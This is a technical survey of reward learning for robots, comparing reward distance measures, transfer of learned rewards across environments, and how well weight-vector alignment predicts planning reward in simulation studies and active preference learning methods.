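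Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the regret of the optimal policy was .778 for EPIC, .782 for DARD and .856 for the STARC distance that uses the correction above. Replacing the Euclidean norm with a sum of absolute values raised the STARC correlation to .873. The choice of norm can matter more than the choice of correction, since one combination of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's correction to .052.

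In large environments, researchers have to estimate the distances by sampling, and the estimates can be poor. For a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it is 0, but the estimate was .90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The order is right, so a researcher could use these numbers to rank learned rewards. But anyone who put .90 into the soundness bound would conclude that the shaped reward, which is harmless, might cause a large loss.

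### When the cosine of the weights is good enough

Skalse and colleagues point out that every STARC distance between two reward functions is within constant factors of the angle between them, after removing the directions that don't affect how policies compare. A policy's total reward is the dot product of the rewards with a list of how often the policy makes each possible step, with later steps counting less. If no two policies' lists differ along some direction, an error in that direction changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policies are better.

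For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this shows when the raw cosine will do. Apply the correction to each feature separately, as if it were a reward, and let G be the matrix of dot products between the corrected features. The cosine between the corrected rewards is then

w'ᵀ G w_user / √( (w'ᵀ G w') · (w_userᵀ G w_user) )

This equals alignment for all weight vectors only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the corrected features are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. Alignment is an adequate substitute if this condition nearly holds. The most abstract test by Dennler and colleagues, which confines features to a ball, probably comes close to meeting it, and that may be why alignment and regret ranked the learning methods in the same order there.

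Alignment doesn't match the corrected cosine when features have unequal scales, as in the example of the cup and the delay in seconds. Correlated features can also make alignment too low. Suppose path length and travel time have equal spreads and a correlation of .98, and the user weights them equally. An estimate that puts all the weight on length has an alignment of .71, but the corrected cosine is .995 because a robot that saves distance also saves time.

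When features are correlated, a high alignment can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the user likes the robot to carry more dishes per trip but dislikes a heavy load, and every extra dish adds one unit of load. With true weights of (1, −.9) on dishes and load, each dish is worth .1 and the robot should carry as many as it can. With the estimate (.9, −1), each dish is worth −.1 and the robot carries as few as it can. The alignment is .994, but the corrected cosine is −1.

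Rescaling every feature to the same spread corrects for differences in units but not for correlation between features. Using the formula above instead of alignment corrects for both, and takes little extra work in a simulation. The calculation has to be repeated for each environment, though, because the correlations can change. For example, dishes and load might not rise together if some of the dishes were made of paper.

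### Rewards that stop working in a new environment

A shaped reward is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a builder removes the hall, so that the side door also opens at the table. If the rewards belong to the robot's actions, the true rewards are still −1 for the side door and −3 for the front door. A robot that learned (−91, 99, −3) will now take the front door and lose 2 in true reward, because it can no longer earn the 99 in the hall that made up for the −91.

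Watching an expert in the old building could not have exposed this error. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares the problem to the way people can do the same thing for different reasons. The reward is only partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited observations leave a set of possible rewards. This is harmless if the robot only has to imitate the expert, but it matters if the robot has to pursue the expert's goals in a new environment.

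A second expert with the same reward can help if the dynamics are different. Each environment has its own set of undetectable changes to the reward. If the two sets have nothing in common except adding the same constant to every reward, full knowledge of both experts' policies fixes the reward up to that constant, and the robot can use it anywhere. Earlier work expressed this as a condition on a matrix,

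rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states, P⁰ and P¹ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another in the two environments, and E matches each state with its available actions. The condition either holds or fails.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that it is not enough when the robot has only a finite set of demonstrations. The paper's example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The expert earns 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability .75 whatever the expert does. In the other, that probability is .25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

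The expert's choices have almost no effect in either environment, so they reveal almost nothing about which state the expert prefers. A learner could conclude that the reward is the negative of the true one. Under that reward, the expert's behaviour is optimal in one environment and nearly optimal in the other, with a shortfall that shrinks with β. The rank condition holds for every β above 0. But in a new environment that allows an agent to stay in state 1, an agent with the negated reward leaves that state whenever it can. Its loss is about 4.81, compared with a value of 10 for staying in state 1 for ever.

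### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. In two dimensions, suppose that perfect demonstrations in one environment would narrow the true reward to a line. Real demonstrations narrow it only to a strip extending a distance r on either side of that line. A second environment gives an equally wide strip at an angle θ to the first, and the true reward lies where the two overlap. The overlap is a small square if the strips cross at right angles, and a long thin diamond if they are nearly parallel. Its farthest corner is r / sin(θ/2) from the centre.

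| Angle between the lines | Distance to the farthest corner | Its square, which governs the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4r | 2r² |
| 10° | 11.5r | 132r² |
| 1° | 115r | about 13,000r² |

The rank condition would accept all three rows, since it fails only when the lines are exactly parallel.

With more states, the lines become planes or higher-dimensional spaces, and two such spaces have several principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already found. Between two environments, the first principal angle is always zero because adding a constant to all rewards is undetectable in both, so the second takes the place of θ.

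Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most ε̂/(c sin²(θ₂/2)), where c is a constant and θ₂ is the second principal angle between the experts' environments. When the reward is learned from a single expert, their bound is small only if the largest principal angle between the old and new environments is small, because the bound includes a term proportional to the squared sine of that angle, which more demonstrations don't reduce. A robot can therefore prepare for unfamiliar places by learning in two very different ones, or it can learn in one place and work only in similar ones.

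In simulations on a windy grid, the two experts faced wind from different directions, and stronger wind increased the angle between their environments. With a larger angle, the learned reward transferred better, both to a grid with wind from a new direction and to a windless grid where the actions had swapped meanings.

However, these bounds are very weak as numerical guarantees. In the standard version, the constant includes a factor of exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest permitted reward and τ measures how randomly the expert acts. With γ = .9 and R = τ = 1, this factor alone is almost 500 million. The proofs also assume that the expert takes every action with some nonzero probability. An expert who always takes the best action reveals less about how much better that action is than the others, and the bound gets weaker as τ falls. The theory allows a separate reward for every state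 and action, so a robot whose reward depends on only a handful of features may do better, because so few features can seldom reproduce a shaping term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that such restrictions could make transfer easier, but they don't analyse them.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their learner chooses the environment for each new demonstration. Once the estimate is close enough to the truth, they show that the loss in an environment P is at most a constant times

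(w' − w_user)ᵀ H_P (w' − w_user)

The matrix H_P measures how strongly the best policy in P responds to changes in each direction of the weights. It is zero along directions that don't affect that policy, including those equivalent to shaping.

The bound is quadratic in the weight error, like the earlier bound for smoothly varying plans, because the expert and the robot both receive a bonus for acting randomly, which smooths out the jumps between routes. In the two-route kitchen, a robot with the user's weights of (.5, .5) would go round the table 62% of the time, and one with the estimate (.4, .6) would do so 77% of the time. The loss, counting the bonus, is .049, and halving the error to (.45, .55) reduces it to .013. For the estimates (.6, .4) and (.55, .45), the losses are .061 and .015. The theory doesn't cover a robot that always takes the best route under its estimate, which would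 lose either 0 or .5.

The learner first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly chooses the one that would add the most information in directions where it has little. Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss across these environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors, no matter how many environments there are.

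In an environment outside that set, the bound has an extra term of order

g⊥(P) · B²

where B is the largest permitted length of the weight vector and g⊥(P) is the greatest sensitivity of the best policy in P to directions that no training environment reveals. If none of the training kitchens has a wet floor, for instance, the demonstrations contain no evidence about the user's weight on slipping. More of them would not shrink this term, and the only remedy is to add a kitchen with a wet floor.

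Villin and colleagues ran experiments on sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the result on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the evenly diverse sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In the unevenly diverse sets, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

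| Method | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helped most where some environments were nearly redundant. More surprisingly, when the demonstrations came from a single environment, a copied policy did better than a learned reward on both kinds of set (bottom two rows), although researchers usually justify learning a reward by saying that it transfers better. On the evenly diverse sets, seeing the expert in several environments made far more difference than how the learner chose among them, though the choice made more difference on the unevenly diverse sets.

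In a test with random mazes, the active learner often asked for demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. Active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. All these tests used small environments that the researchers could solve exactly, simulated experts who followed the assumed model, and a known degree of randomness.

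### Deploying a reward that the data rule out

If no further demonstrations are available, the robot still has to act on some reward. Most algorithms choose more or less arbitrarily among the rewards that fit the data, called the feasible set. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing based on how the reward will be used. They define an error for each use, such as the regret of planning with the wrong reward, and select the reward whose largest error over the feasible set is smallest.

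They prove that this reward may lie outside the feasible set. In their example, someone who is late drives at 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. This person either always drives at 100 or does so only when late and otherwise drives at 50. The safest prediction for a day when the driver has plenty of time is 75 km/h. This is certain to be wrong, but only by 25, while predicting 50 or 100 could be wrong by 50.

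In planning, too, a robot can do best by using a weight vector that it knows is not the user's. Suppose the robot knows that its user cares only about path length or only about risk, but not which, so the feasible weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One route has a length of 0 and a risk of 10, another has a length of 10 and a risk of 0, and a third has 2 of each. Planning with either feasible vector leads to one of the first two routes, which may be 10 worse for the user than the best route. Planning with (.5, .5) leads to the third route, which is 2 worse than the best in either case.

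The example relies on the gap between the two candidates. When a user compares trajectories without error, the weights consistent with the answers form a single convex region, so any average of them is also consistent. Gaps appear when the robot knows that users come in a few distinct types.

The benefit of the robust choice depends on the error measure. If the error is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as the difference in speed does, the robust choice can at most halve the worst-case error. Planning regret has neither property, and the robust choice can reduce its worst case to zero. For example, suppose the feasible set contains one reward that makes all policies equally good and another that strongly favours one of them. A learner that returns the first reward may follow any policy and incur the largest possible loss, whereas a learner that returns the second loses nothing,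 whichever of the two is true.

Because the choice of reward depends on its use, a robot that needs a reward for two purposes may need two different rewards. An engineer can calculate the chosen reward's worst-case error without knowing the true reward, and can therefore check that error against a tolerance before deployment. The check relies on the assumption that the true reward lies in the feasible set, which a wrong model of the user would violate. The later version of the paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keeps the worst-case approach and adds Rob-ReL, an algorithm with guarantees for the narrower task of judging which of two policies the user prefers.

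## Simulations that test how well alignment predicts reward

The proofs of unbounded loss rely on planning problems chosen to suit the error in the weights. Simulations can show what happens when the problems aren't chosen this way. Wilde and Alonso-Mora begin with the robot on Dubins paths, where the features are path length and jerk. Two estimates, (.4, .6) and (.6, .4), have the same alignment of .98 but lose .08 and .52 respectively with one goal. With another goal, the second estimate does better. These losses are modest as a share of the best achievable reward. Relative reward is .98 for the first estimate and .92 for the second with the first goal, and .95 and 1 with the second goal. All four values are well above two thirds, the lowest possible value for these weights.

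Wilde and Alonso-Mora also plot the reward of every estimate whose weights sum to 1, for five evenly spaced users. The curves for the two goals look very different.

### Correlations over random weight vectors

The main experiment repeats this comparison many times in three tasks. In Dubins, the robot has a third feature, closeness to people. Driver is a widely used car simulation whose four features describe speed, lane keeping, orientation on the road and closeness to another car. In Server, a robot arm serves drinks, and eight features describe the choice of drink and how the arm moves over a plate and a stove. The Server trajectories come from a real robot that Wilde and colleagues used in 2021.

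For each task, Wilde and Alonso-Mora draw 100 weight vectors, sampling each weight uniformly between 0 and 1. They pick one vector as the user's and treat all 100 as estimates a learner might have produced. They run the planner on each estimate and correlate alignment with relative reward. With 40 random seeds, this gives 1,000 pairs of a user and an instance.

Two correlation coefficients measure how well alignment predicts reward. Pearson's measures how closely the relationship between them follows a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the order of the estimates by alignment matches their order by reward.

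| Task | Mean Pearson | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest | Mean Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins | .41 | .28 | −.30, .96 | .50 |
| Driver | .45 | .32 | −.39, .96 | .56 |
| Server | .45 | .18 | −.06, .87 | .42 |

Alignment therefore predicts reward to some extent. The means and standard deviations imply that a linear fit on alignment explains, on average, between 23% and 30% of the variation in relative reward. But for some users and instances alignment predicts reward almost perfectly, while for others better-aligned estimates tend to produce lower reward.

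The two-route kitchen shows how this can happen even when the instance and the estimates stay the same. If both weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot goes round the table for 62.5% of estimates. All three users below prefer that route.

| User's weights on length and risk | Average alignment of a random estimate | Correlation of alignment with relative reward | Loss on the wrong route |
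|---|---|---|---|
| (.2, .8) | .79 | .86 | 2.6 |
| (.5, .5) | .92 | .24 | .5 |
| (.55, .45) | .91 | −.12 | .15 |

The user with weights (.2, .8) is far from the border at which the planner switches routes, so the estimates on the wrong side of it are also poorly aligned. The user with weights (.55, .45) is close to the border. For this user, the planner takes the wrong route with the estimate (.6, .4), which has an alignment of .995, and the right route with (0, 1), which has an alignment of .63. This user also loses the least reward when the planner takes the wrong route. A low correlation between alignment and reward therefore doesn't mean that the losses are large, since it can occur in a task where almost any estimate leads to good performance.

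Wilde and Alonso-Mora sort their plots into four patterns:

- In some instances the relationship is roughly linear, and alignment is a good guide. Two of the five Driver users whose results they plot show this in four of five instances.
- In easy instances, most estimates with an alignment above .5 earn close to the best reward. Alignment then makes the estimates look much worse than they are.
- In other instances, reward rises with alignment but stays low until alignment is very high. For one Dubins user, estimates with an alignment of about .95 have a normalised relative reward below .25.
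- The rest have little or no structure, so alignment says almost nothing reliable about reward.

The third pattern is the one that should worry a researcher who reports only alignment. However, the figure of .25 comes from a plot of normalised rewards, so it does not mean that the robot earned a quarter of the best achievable reward. If the scale runs from the worst sampled estimate to the best, an estimate can score low even if it loses little reward. On such a scale, the estimate (.6, .4) would score 0 in the kitchen for the user with equal weights, although its relative reward is .9.

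### Predicting reward in a new instance

Wilde and Alonso-Mora next test scoring an estimate by the reward it earns in a training instance instead of by its alignment. For the same random vectors, they correlate the relative reward in one instance with the relative reward in others. Alignment is the same in every instance, so its correlations with reward also show how well it would predict performance in a new one, and the two predictors can be compared directly.

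| Task | Training reward, mean Pearson | Alignment, mean Pearson | Training reward, mean Spearman | Alignment, mean Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins | .44 | .41 | .45 | .50 |
| Driver | .48 | .45 | .76 | .56 |
| Server | .80 | .45 | .80 | .42 |

In Dubins, the result of running the planner on one instance predicts the result on the next only slightly better than alignment does. In Server, it is a much better predictor, with a median Pearson correlation of .91, although the lowest is −.21. One possible reason is that a user who wants a particular drink wants it wherever the plate and the stove are, but the paper does not test this.

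Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the correlations for both Dubins and Driver as weak. That is fair for the Pearson correlations, but the Spearman correlation for Driver is .76 on average, with a median of .83. Spearman measures whether the order of the estimates is preserved, which matters more when choosing between two of them. Estimates that did better in training usually did better in the test too, though the relationship was not linear. In two of the five plotted Driver instances, almost every estimate is close to optimal for four of the five users. When most rewards are this close to the maximum, the relationship can become less linear without any change in the order.

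An earlier experiment, by Wilde and colleagues in 2020, gave a much more favourable result for training performance as a predictor of test performance. They took one Driver scenario for training and made five test scenarios by changing where the other car starts. They generated 40 random users and 200 estimates for each, 8,000 in all. They then tested whether path error in training or weight error, (1 − α)/2, better predicted path error in the test scenarios. Path error is the proportional shortfall of the planned path against the user's best one.

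| Task | Training path error with test path error | Weight error with test path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, 4 features | .92 | .28 |
| Extended Driver, with more features | .80 | .27 |
| Mobile, 19 features | no correlation | no correlation |

The extended version adds features such as distance travelled, sideways movement, acceleration and minimum speed. In Mobile, a robot drives from a start to a goal through a space with 18 areas that the user has marked as desirable or undesirable. One feature per area measures the length of the path inside it, and a final feature measures travel time. The training and test instances have different starts and goals.

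Wilde and colleagues explain the failure in Mobile by noting that these features are local. A path that avoids one bad corridor gives no evidence about a corridor at the other end of the building. The total weight error predicts reward no better because it counts mistakes about all 18 areas, while any one trip depends only on the few areas the robot might cross. Speed and lane keeping, by contrast, matter on every stretch of road. So a training score is most useful when the same trade-offs recur in the test, which agrees with the theory of transfer between environments.

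In the 2020 experiment, the test error was zero in every Driver scenario when the weight error was at most .01. A weight error of .01 is an alignment of .98, the same as for the two Dubins estimates, one of which lost .52. So the threshold that gave the best path in the Driver scenarios can't serve as a general rule.

The threshold should be treated with caution even for Driver, for two reasons. First, it may rest on few estimates, since only about 14 of the 8,000 would have an alignment above .98 if they were uniform over all directions in four dimensions. Second, the planner ran a numerical optimizer, then replaced the result whenever a path from a precomputed table scored better under the same weights. If it often returned paths from the table, many nearby weight vectors would produce the same path, making a test error of exactly zero easier to reach.

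### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Both papers use the Driver simulation with much the same four features, but the Pearson correlation between training and test performance is .92 in the 2020 experiment and .48 in the later one. Wilde and Alonso-Mora do not discuss the difference. Several differences in design could explain it, but no experiment has tested their effects separately.

The most likely explanation is pooling. Wilde and Alonso-Mora calculate a separate correlation for each user and pair of instances, then average the results. The 2020 paper reports one correlation per task, apparently calculated over all users together. Some users are easy to please in every scenario and others are hard to please in every scenario, and these differences can produce a high pooled correlation even if training errors don't predict which estimate will do better for a given user. Suppose one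 user's two estimates have path errors of .01 and .03 in training and .03 and .01 in the test, and another user's have .5 and .6 in training and .6 and .5 in the test. Each user's better estimate in training is the worse one in the test, so the correlation for each user is −1, but the correlation across all four points is .96.

Pooling could also explain why the weight error did worse in 2020. When weight vectors are uniform over all directions, weight errors have the same distribution for every user, so they can't reflect which users are hard to please. The later paper's correlations for Driver are .45 for alignment and .48 for training reward. If these hold within each user, and 61% of the variation in path error is between users and carries over fully from training to test, pooling lowers the .45 to .28 and raises the .48 to .80. The 61% was chosen to reproduce the .28, but the .80 follows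 from it and covers most of the gap between .48 and .92. This only shows that pooling could have such an effect, since neither paper reports how much of the variation is between users.

The two papers also drew weights from different ranges. The 2020 paper's learning experiments draw users from the whole unit sphere, including negative weights, and Wilde and colleagues remark that some of these users are irrational. A negative weight on heading, for instance, rewards a car for not following the road. If the transfer test used the same sampling, some estimates would have sent the car off course in every scenario, and such failures are easy to predict from training. The later paper allows no negative weights, so the estimates it compares are all more or less sensible.

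The test instances may have been more alike in the 2020 simulations, where only the other car's starting state changed. Wilde and colleagues may also have averaged each estimate's error over the five test scenarios before computing the correlation. Averaging removes some of the variation specific to each scenario, but its effect is limited. If every pair of scenarios correlates at .48, the correlation of one scenario with the average of five others is about .63.

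Normalisation probably matters only when results are pooled. Rescaling all the rewards for one user in one instance doesn't change the correlation for that user and instance. In the 2020 test, however, the path error is calculated by dividing by the user's best achievable value. If that value is small for a user, their errors will be large in both training and test, which looks like agreement between the two in a pooled correlation.

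If pooling is the main reason, the later design is the better guide for a robot with one user, because the robot has to choose which of several estimates suits that person. Information about whether the person is harder to please than others doesn't help with that choice.

### Random vectors in place of learned estimates

Neither transfer test depends on how a learner got its estimates, and the 2022 experiment involves no learning. The results therefore don't depend on one algorithm, but this also affects what the correlations mean.

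Even random vectors are fairly well aligned if they have no negative weights, because they all point into the same corner of the space. The average alignment between two of them is about .80 with three features, .78 with four and .76 with eight. With four features, the standard deviation is about .15; if the weights could have either sign, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation .5.

A narrow range weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged, much as height poorly predicts success among professional basketball players. The standard correction extends the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, over the wider range, which would raise the .45 for Driver to about .85. That figure is only an illustration, because the relationship between alignment and reward is often not a straight line, and because the restriction to positive weights is realistic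 when everyone dislikes delay and collisions. The 2020 experiment is also evidence that range is not the whole explanation. The correlation for the weight error there was only .28, apparently with a wider range of weights, although pooling may have lowered that figure.

The experiment also has few estimates at high alignment, the range that matters most for a working learner. With eight features, a hundred random vectors will seldom include one with an alignment above .98, apart from the user's own vector. Learners often finish well above the average alignment of random vectors, and a correlation dominated by alignments between .6 and .9 doesn't show how much reward a learner gains by going from .95 to .99. A more direct test would take many estimates at each level of alignment and report the typical and worst reward at that level.

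Learned estimates also err in particular directions, which depend on the robot's questions and its model of the user. A robot using learned estimates could therefore earn more or less reward than one using random estimates with the same alignment, and the correlation between alignment and reward could be higher or lower than .45.

Dennler and colleagues provide some evidence from estimates that were actually learned from a simulated user's rankings of trajectories. They compared three ways of choosing the trajectories to rank. Infogain picks the most informative ones, CMA-ES searches for ones the user will rank highly, and CMA-ES-IG combines the two aims. The figures below are averages over the course of learning, and all are for tasks with four features.

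| Task | Infogain: alignment, regret | CMA-ES-IG: alignment, regret | CMA-ES: alignment, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | .933, .019 | .921, .023 | .903, .037 |
| Driving | .948, .016 | .933, .028 | .928, .032 |
| Designing a robot's face | .960, .005 | .946, .015 | .943, .016 |

In each of these tasks, the method with the higher alignment also has the lower regret. The features in the spacecraft and driving tasks come from neural networks, so this pattern also holds outside the idealised test with features in a ball.

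This is compatible with weak correlations for individual estimates, because averaging over many users cancels most of the scatter. Suppose alignment and reward correlate at .45, with normally distributed scatter around a straight line, and two estimates differ in alignment by half a standard deviation. The better-aligned estimate yields more reward only about 57% of the time. If two learning methods differ by the same amount on average, and each is tested on 100 users, the better-aligned method has the higher average reward about 96% of the time. Alignment can therefore be a reasonable way to compare methods even if it is a poor way to decide whether one robot has learned enough about one person. The calculation assumes that the same line fits both methods, which may not hold if one method is designed to ignore weights that don't affect behaviour.

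All these users are simulated, but some studies with real people also assign them a true weight vector, as Mirenzi and Admoni did with their table-setting pictures. In *CRED*, 25 participants answered six questions per task under each method, following instructions to keep a robot arm away from electronics or a delivery robot off asphalt. The researchers translated the instructions into weights, such as −2 for passing over electronics and −.1 for passing over fruit. Rewards learned with the paper's own method had a median correlation of .97 with the assigned rewards in the tabletop task and .78 in the delivery task. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) assigned five reward functions to each of seven people in a grid world. These studies include real human mistakes, but they don't show whether a closer estimate would have pleased the participants more.

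*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors. In the paper's own study, participants often gave different ratings to trajectories that earned similar amounts under the task's built-in reward, while simulated raters did not. The paper's method still performed almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. This is encouraging for using simulations to test learning, but performance was scored by the built-in reward, which leaves out whatever else the participants were rating.

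## Learning experiments that aim at weights or at behaviour

Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew their estimates at random, but a learner's estimates depend on the questions it asks, and users will answer only a limited number. Each comparison of two trajectories gives little information, so in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) has the robot choose which two to show, which is called active preference learning. The robot can choose them to learn the most about the weights or to find the trajectory the user would like best, and these aims often require different questions.

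Information gain, the method of Bıyık and colleagues, aims at the weights. It picks the question Q with the largest expected drop in entropy H, which measures the robot's uncertainty in bits:

gain(Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer to Q)]

Suppose the kitchen robot knows that the user puts .1, .2, .3 or .6 of the total weight on path length, each equally likely, and that the user never makes mistakes. The best question by this rule splits the four candidates evenly. The robot could ask whether it should take a path 3 metres longer to remove one point of risk. A user at .1 or .2 would say yes and one at .3 or .6 would say no, so the answer gives the robot one bit of information. But after a no, the robot still can't tell which route to take, because a user at .3 wants the way round and a user at .6 wants the direct route.

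Asking about the two routes themselves separates a share of .6 from the three lower shares. The answer provides only .81 bits of information, but that one answer is enough to choose the route. The three lower shares lie in the same equivalence region, so telling them apart would not change the choice in this kitchen.

### The maximum-regret algorithm

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues proposed choosing the question by how much reward a mistake could cost. Their algorithm works as follows:

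1. Draw a set of weight vectors at random and plan the best path for each.
2. For every pair of vectors, calculate the regret of following the first vector's path if the second is true, and the regret of following the second's path if the first is true. Add the two, then multiply by the current probability of each vector.
3. Show the user the two paths that belong to the highest-scoring pair.
4. Update the probabilities. The experiments assume that the user picks the better path 85% of the time, so the robot multiplies the probability of each vector that agrees with the answer by .85 and that of each other vector by .15, then rescales.
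5. Repeat from step 2. After the last question, plan a path with the average of the vectors, weighted by their probabilities.

In the kitchen, the pair .1 and .6 scores highest. A user at .1 loses 3.3 on the direct route and a user at .6 loses .2 on the way round, which makes 3.5 before multiplying by the probabilities. Any two of the lower shares score zero because they lead to the same route. The robot therefore shows the two routes. (The example measures regret as a difference in reward, as the researchers did in 2021. The 2020 paper uses ratios.)

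The main difficulty of the method is its first step, which requires a planner that can find the best path for any weights. Finding the worst pair exactly is a hard non-convex problem, so the algorithm works from a sample. For the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues planned paths for 200 weight vectors. In Mobile, the task with 18 marked areas, every new start and goal needed its own set of paths. With information gain, the robot could instead choose among 500,000 pairs of random driving paths without planning any of them. Once the best paths are available, though, maximum regret takes less computation than information gain, because it doesn't require working out how each possible answer would change the belief.

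### Ten questions in three tasks

Wilde and colleagues compared the two methods by weight error and path error over ten questions, with 200 repetitions for each task.

| Task | Weight error | Path error with information gain | Path error with maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | smaller with information gain | slightly lower in the last two rounds | lower between rounds 2 and 8 |
| Extended Driver | little progress with either method | median about .05 after 10 questions, with little progress after 6 | mean and median close to 0 after 8 questions |
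| Mobile | equally poor with both | median 0 after 8 questions, but mean still about .15 | 0 in nearly all trials after 5 questions, with a mean of about .05 because of outliers |

In Driver, more accurate weight estimates did not clearly lead to better behaviour. In Mobile, one method found the right path even though its weight estimates were as inaccurate as the other method's.

The Mobile result is less surprising given that finding the best path takes much less information than learning the weights. Ten answers leave at least nine of the 19 weight directions unconstrained, whichever questions the robot asks. But the robot had only 5 to 32 stored paths, depending on the start and goal, and five binary answers can single out one of 32 if each answer halves the set. Both methods chose their questions from these stored paths, so the difference in path error comes from how they chose the questions.

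The maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer. In Driver, the simulated user gave the correct answer with an average probability of .94, compared with .84 for information gain. The figures were .96 and .92 in Extended Driver, and .99 for both methods in Mobile. Two paths are usually easy to tell apart when mistaking one for the other would lead to high regret, so the method tends to produce easy questions even though it doesn't select for ease.

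These learning curves measure success on the task the robot asked about. Path errors in Mobile didn't carry over from one instance to another, so a robot that finds a nearly perfect path there after five questions may have learned very little about the next trip.

### Learning the reward up to a chosen kind of agreement

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, accept that information gain wastes questions but object that maximum regret depends on an efficient planner. An acquisition function is the score by which a learner picks its next question. In theirs, the designer supplies a function f(w, w') that measures how well two weight vectors agree in the respects that matter, and the robot asks the question that maximizes

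score(Q) = Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) · P(q | w') · f(w, w')] / E[P(q | w)]

The vectors w and w' are independent draws from the robot's current belief. The score is the expected agreement between two vectors drawn from the belief the robot would have after the user answers. Bayes' rule lets the robot compute this by reweighting a single set of samples, rather than drawing new samples for every answer to every possible question.

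In the kitchen with four candidates, let f be 1 if two vectors lead to the same route and 0 otherwise. The question about 3 extra metres scores .75, because the remaining candidates always agree on the route after a yes, and two random draws from them agree half the time after a no. The question about the two routes scores 1, so the robot asks it. Ellis and colleagues also prove that information gain is a special case of their rule, in which f is the logarithm of the probability of w after the answer.

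An f that compared best routes would require running the planner again. The three versions that Ellis and colleagues test avoid this by comparing rewards rather than plans. One measures how much probability each weight vector gives to the answers that score higher under the other. Another uses the EPIC distance. The third, called ρ-projection, converts each reward function into Boltzmann probabilities over a fixed list of trajectories and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The trajectories can come from the environment where the robot will work, even if the questions have to come from a different one.

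The ρ-projection may lead the learner to ask questions about how consistently the user chooses, which a robot that only needs to plan doesn't need to know. For the two kitchen routes, it puts (.5, .5) and (5, 5) at a distance of .52, though these weights always produce the same plan, and it puts (.5, .5) and (.4, .6) only .21 apart.

In all three experiments, the robot learned in one domain and Ellis and colleagues scored the reward in another.

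| Domain | Questions about | Reward scored on | What the robot had to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | trajectories with 15 normally distributed features | trajectories in which ten of the features are always close to −1 or 1 | 15 weights |
| Feeding a patient | a Sawyer robot arm | a Jaco robot arm | where to hold the spoon |
| Quality of writing | comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions | comments from a forum on philosophy | weights on tone, readability and relevance |

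The new rule outperformed information gain in each domain, by up to 85%. In the synthetic domain, each version did best on the measure it was built to maximize. On the Reddit comments, the version based on predicted answers did best even on the ρ-projection measure, perhaps because the rule looks only one question ahead.

Simulated users gave all the answers, including those about real comments, and none of the three scores involves planning with the learned reward. The experiments therefore show that a learner gets more of whichever kind of agreement it aims at, but not how much better the robot would behave.

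### Sliders instead of choices

A robot can also learn more from each question by asking for a more detailed answer. In 2021, Wilde and colleagues gave users a slider that runs from a strong preference for one trajectory, through indifference, to a strong preference for the other. In their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until the slider reaches the end of the scale.

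When a user with weights (.5, .5) picks the way round, the robot learns only that the share on length is below four sevenths. Suppose the user instead moves the slider a tenth of the way towards that route, and the robot knows that the full distance stands for 5 units of reward. The difference in reward is then .5, and if the weights sum to 1, the share must be exactly .5. In practice the robot has to learn what the full distance stands for along with the weights.

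For users who make no errors, Wilde and colleagues prove that the slider's worst case is never worse than that of ordinary choices about the same questions. The worst case is the lowest score that any weight vector consistent with the answers could receive, and the result holds for both alignment and relative reward. Every vector that fits the slider positions also fits the corresponding choices, so the slider's candidates are a subset of those left by choices, and their lowest score can't be lower. The result doesn't cover noisy users or the average estimate.

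The simulations used a driving task with ten features and 284 runs per method, and the choices included an "about equal" option. These averages come from the paper's appendix, whose alignment figures differ slightly from those in the main text.

| Answers and questions | Alignment after 5 | Relative reward after 5 | Alignment after 20 | Relative reward after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
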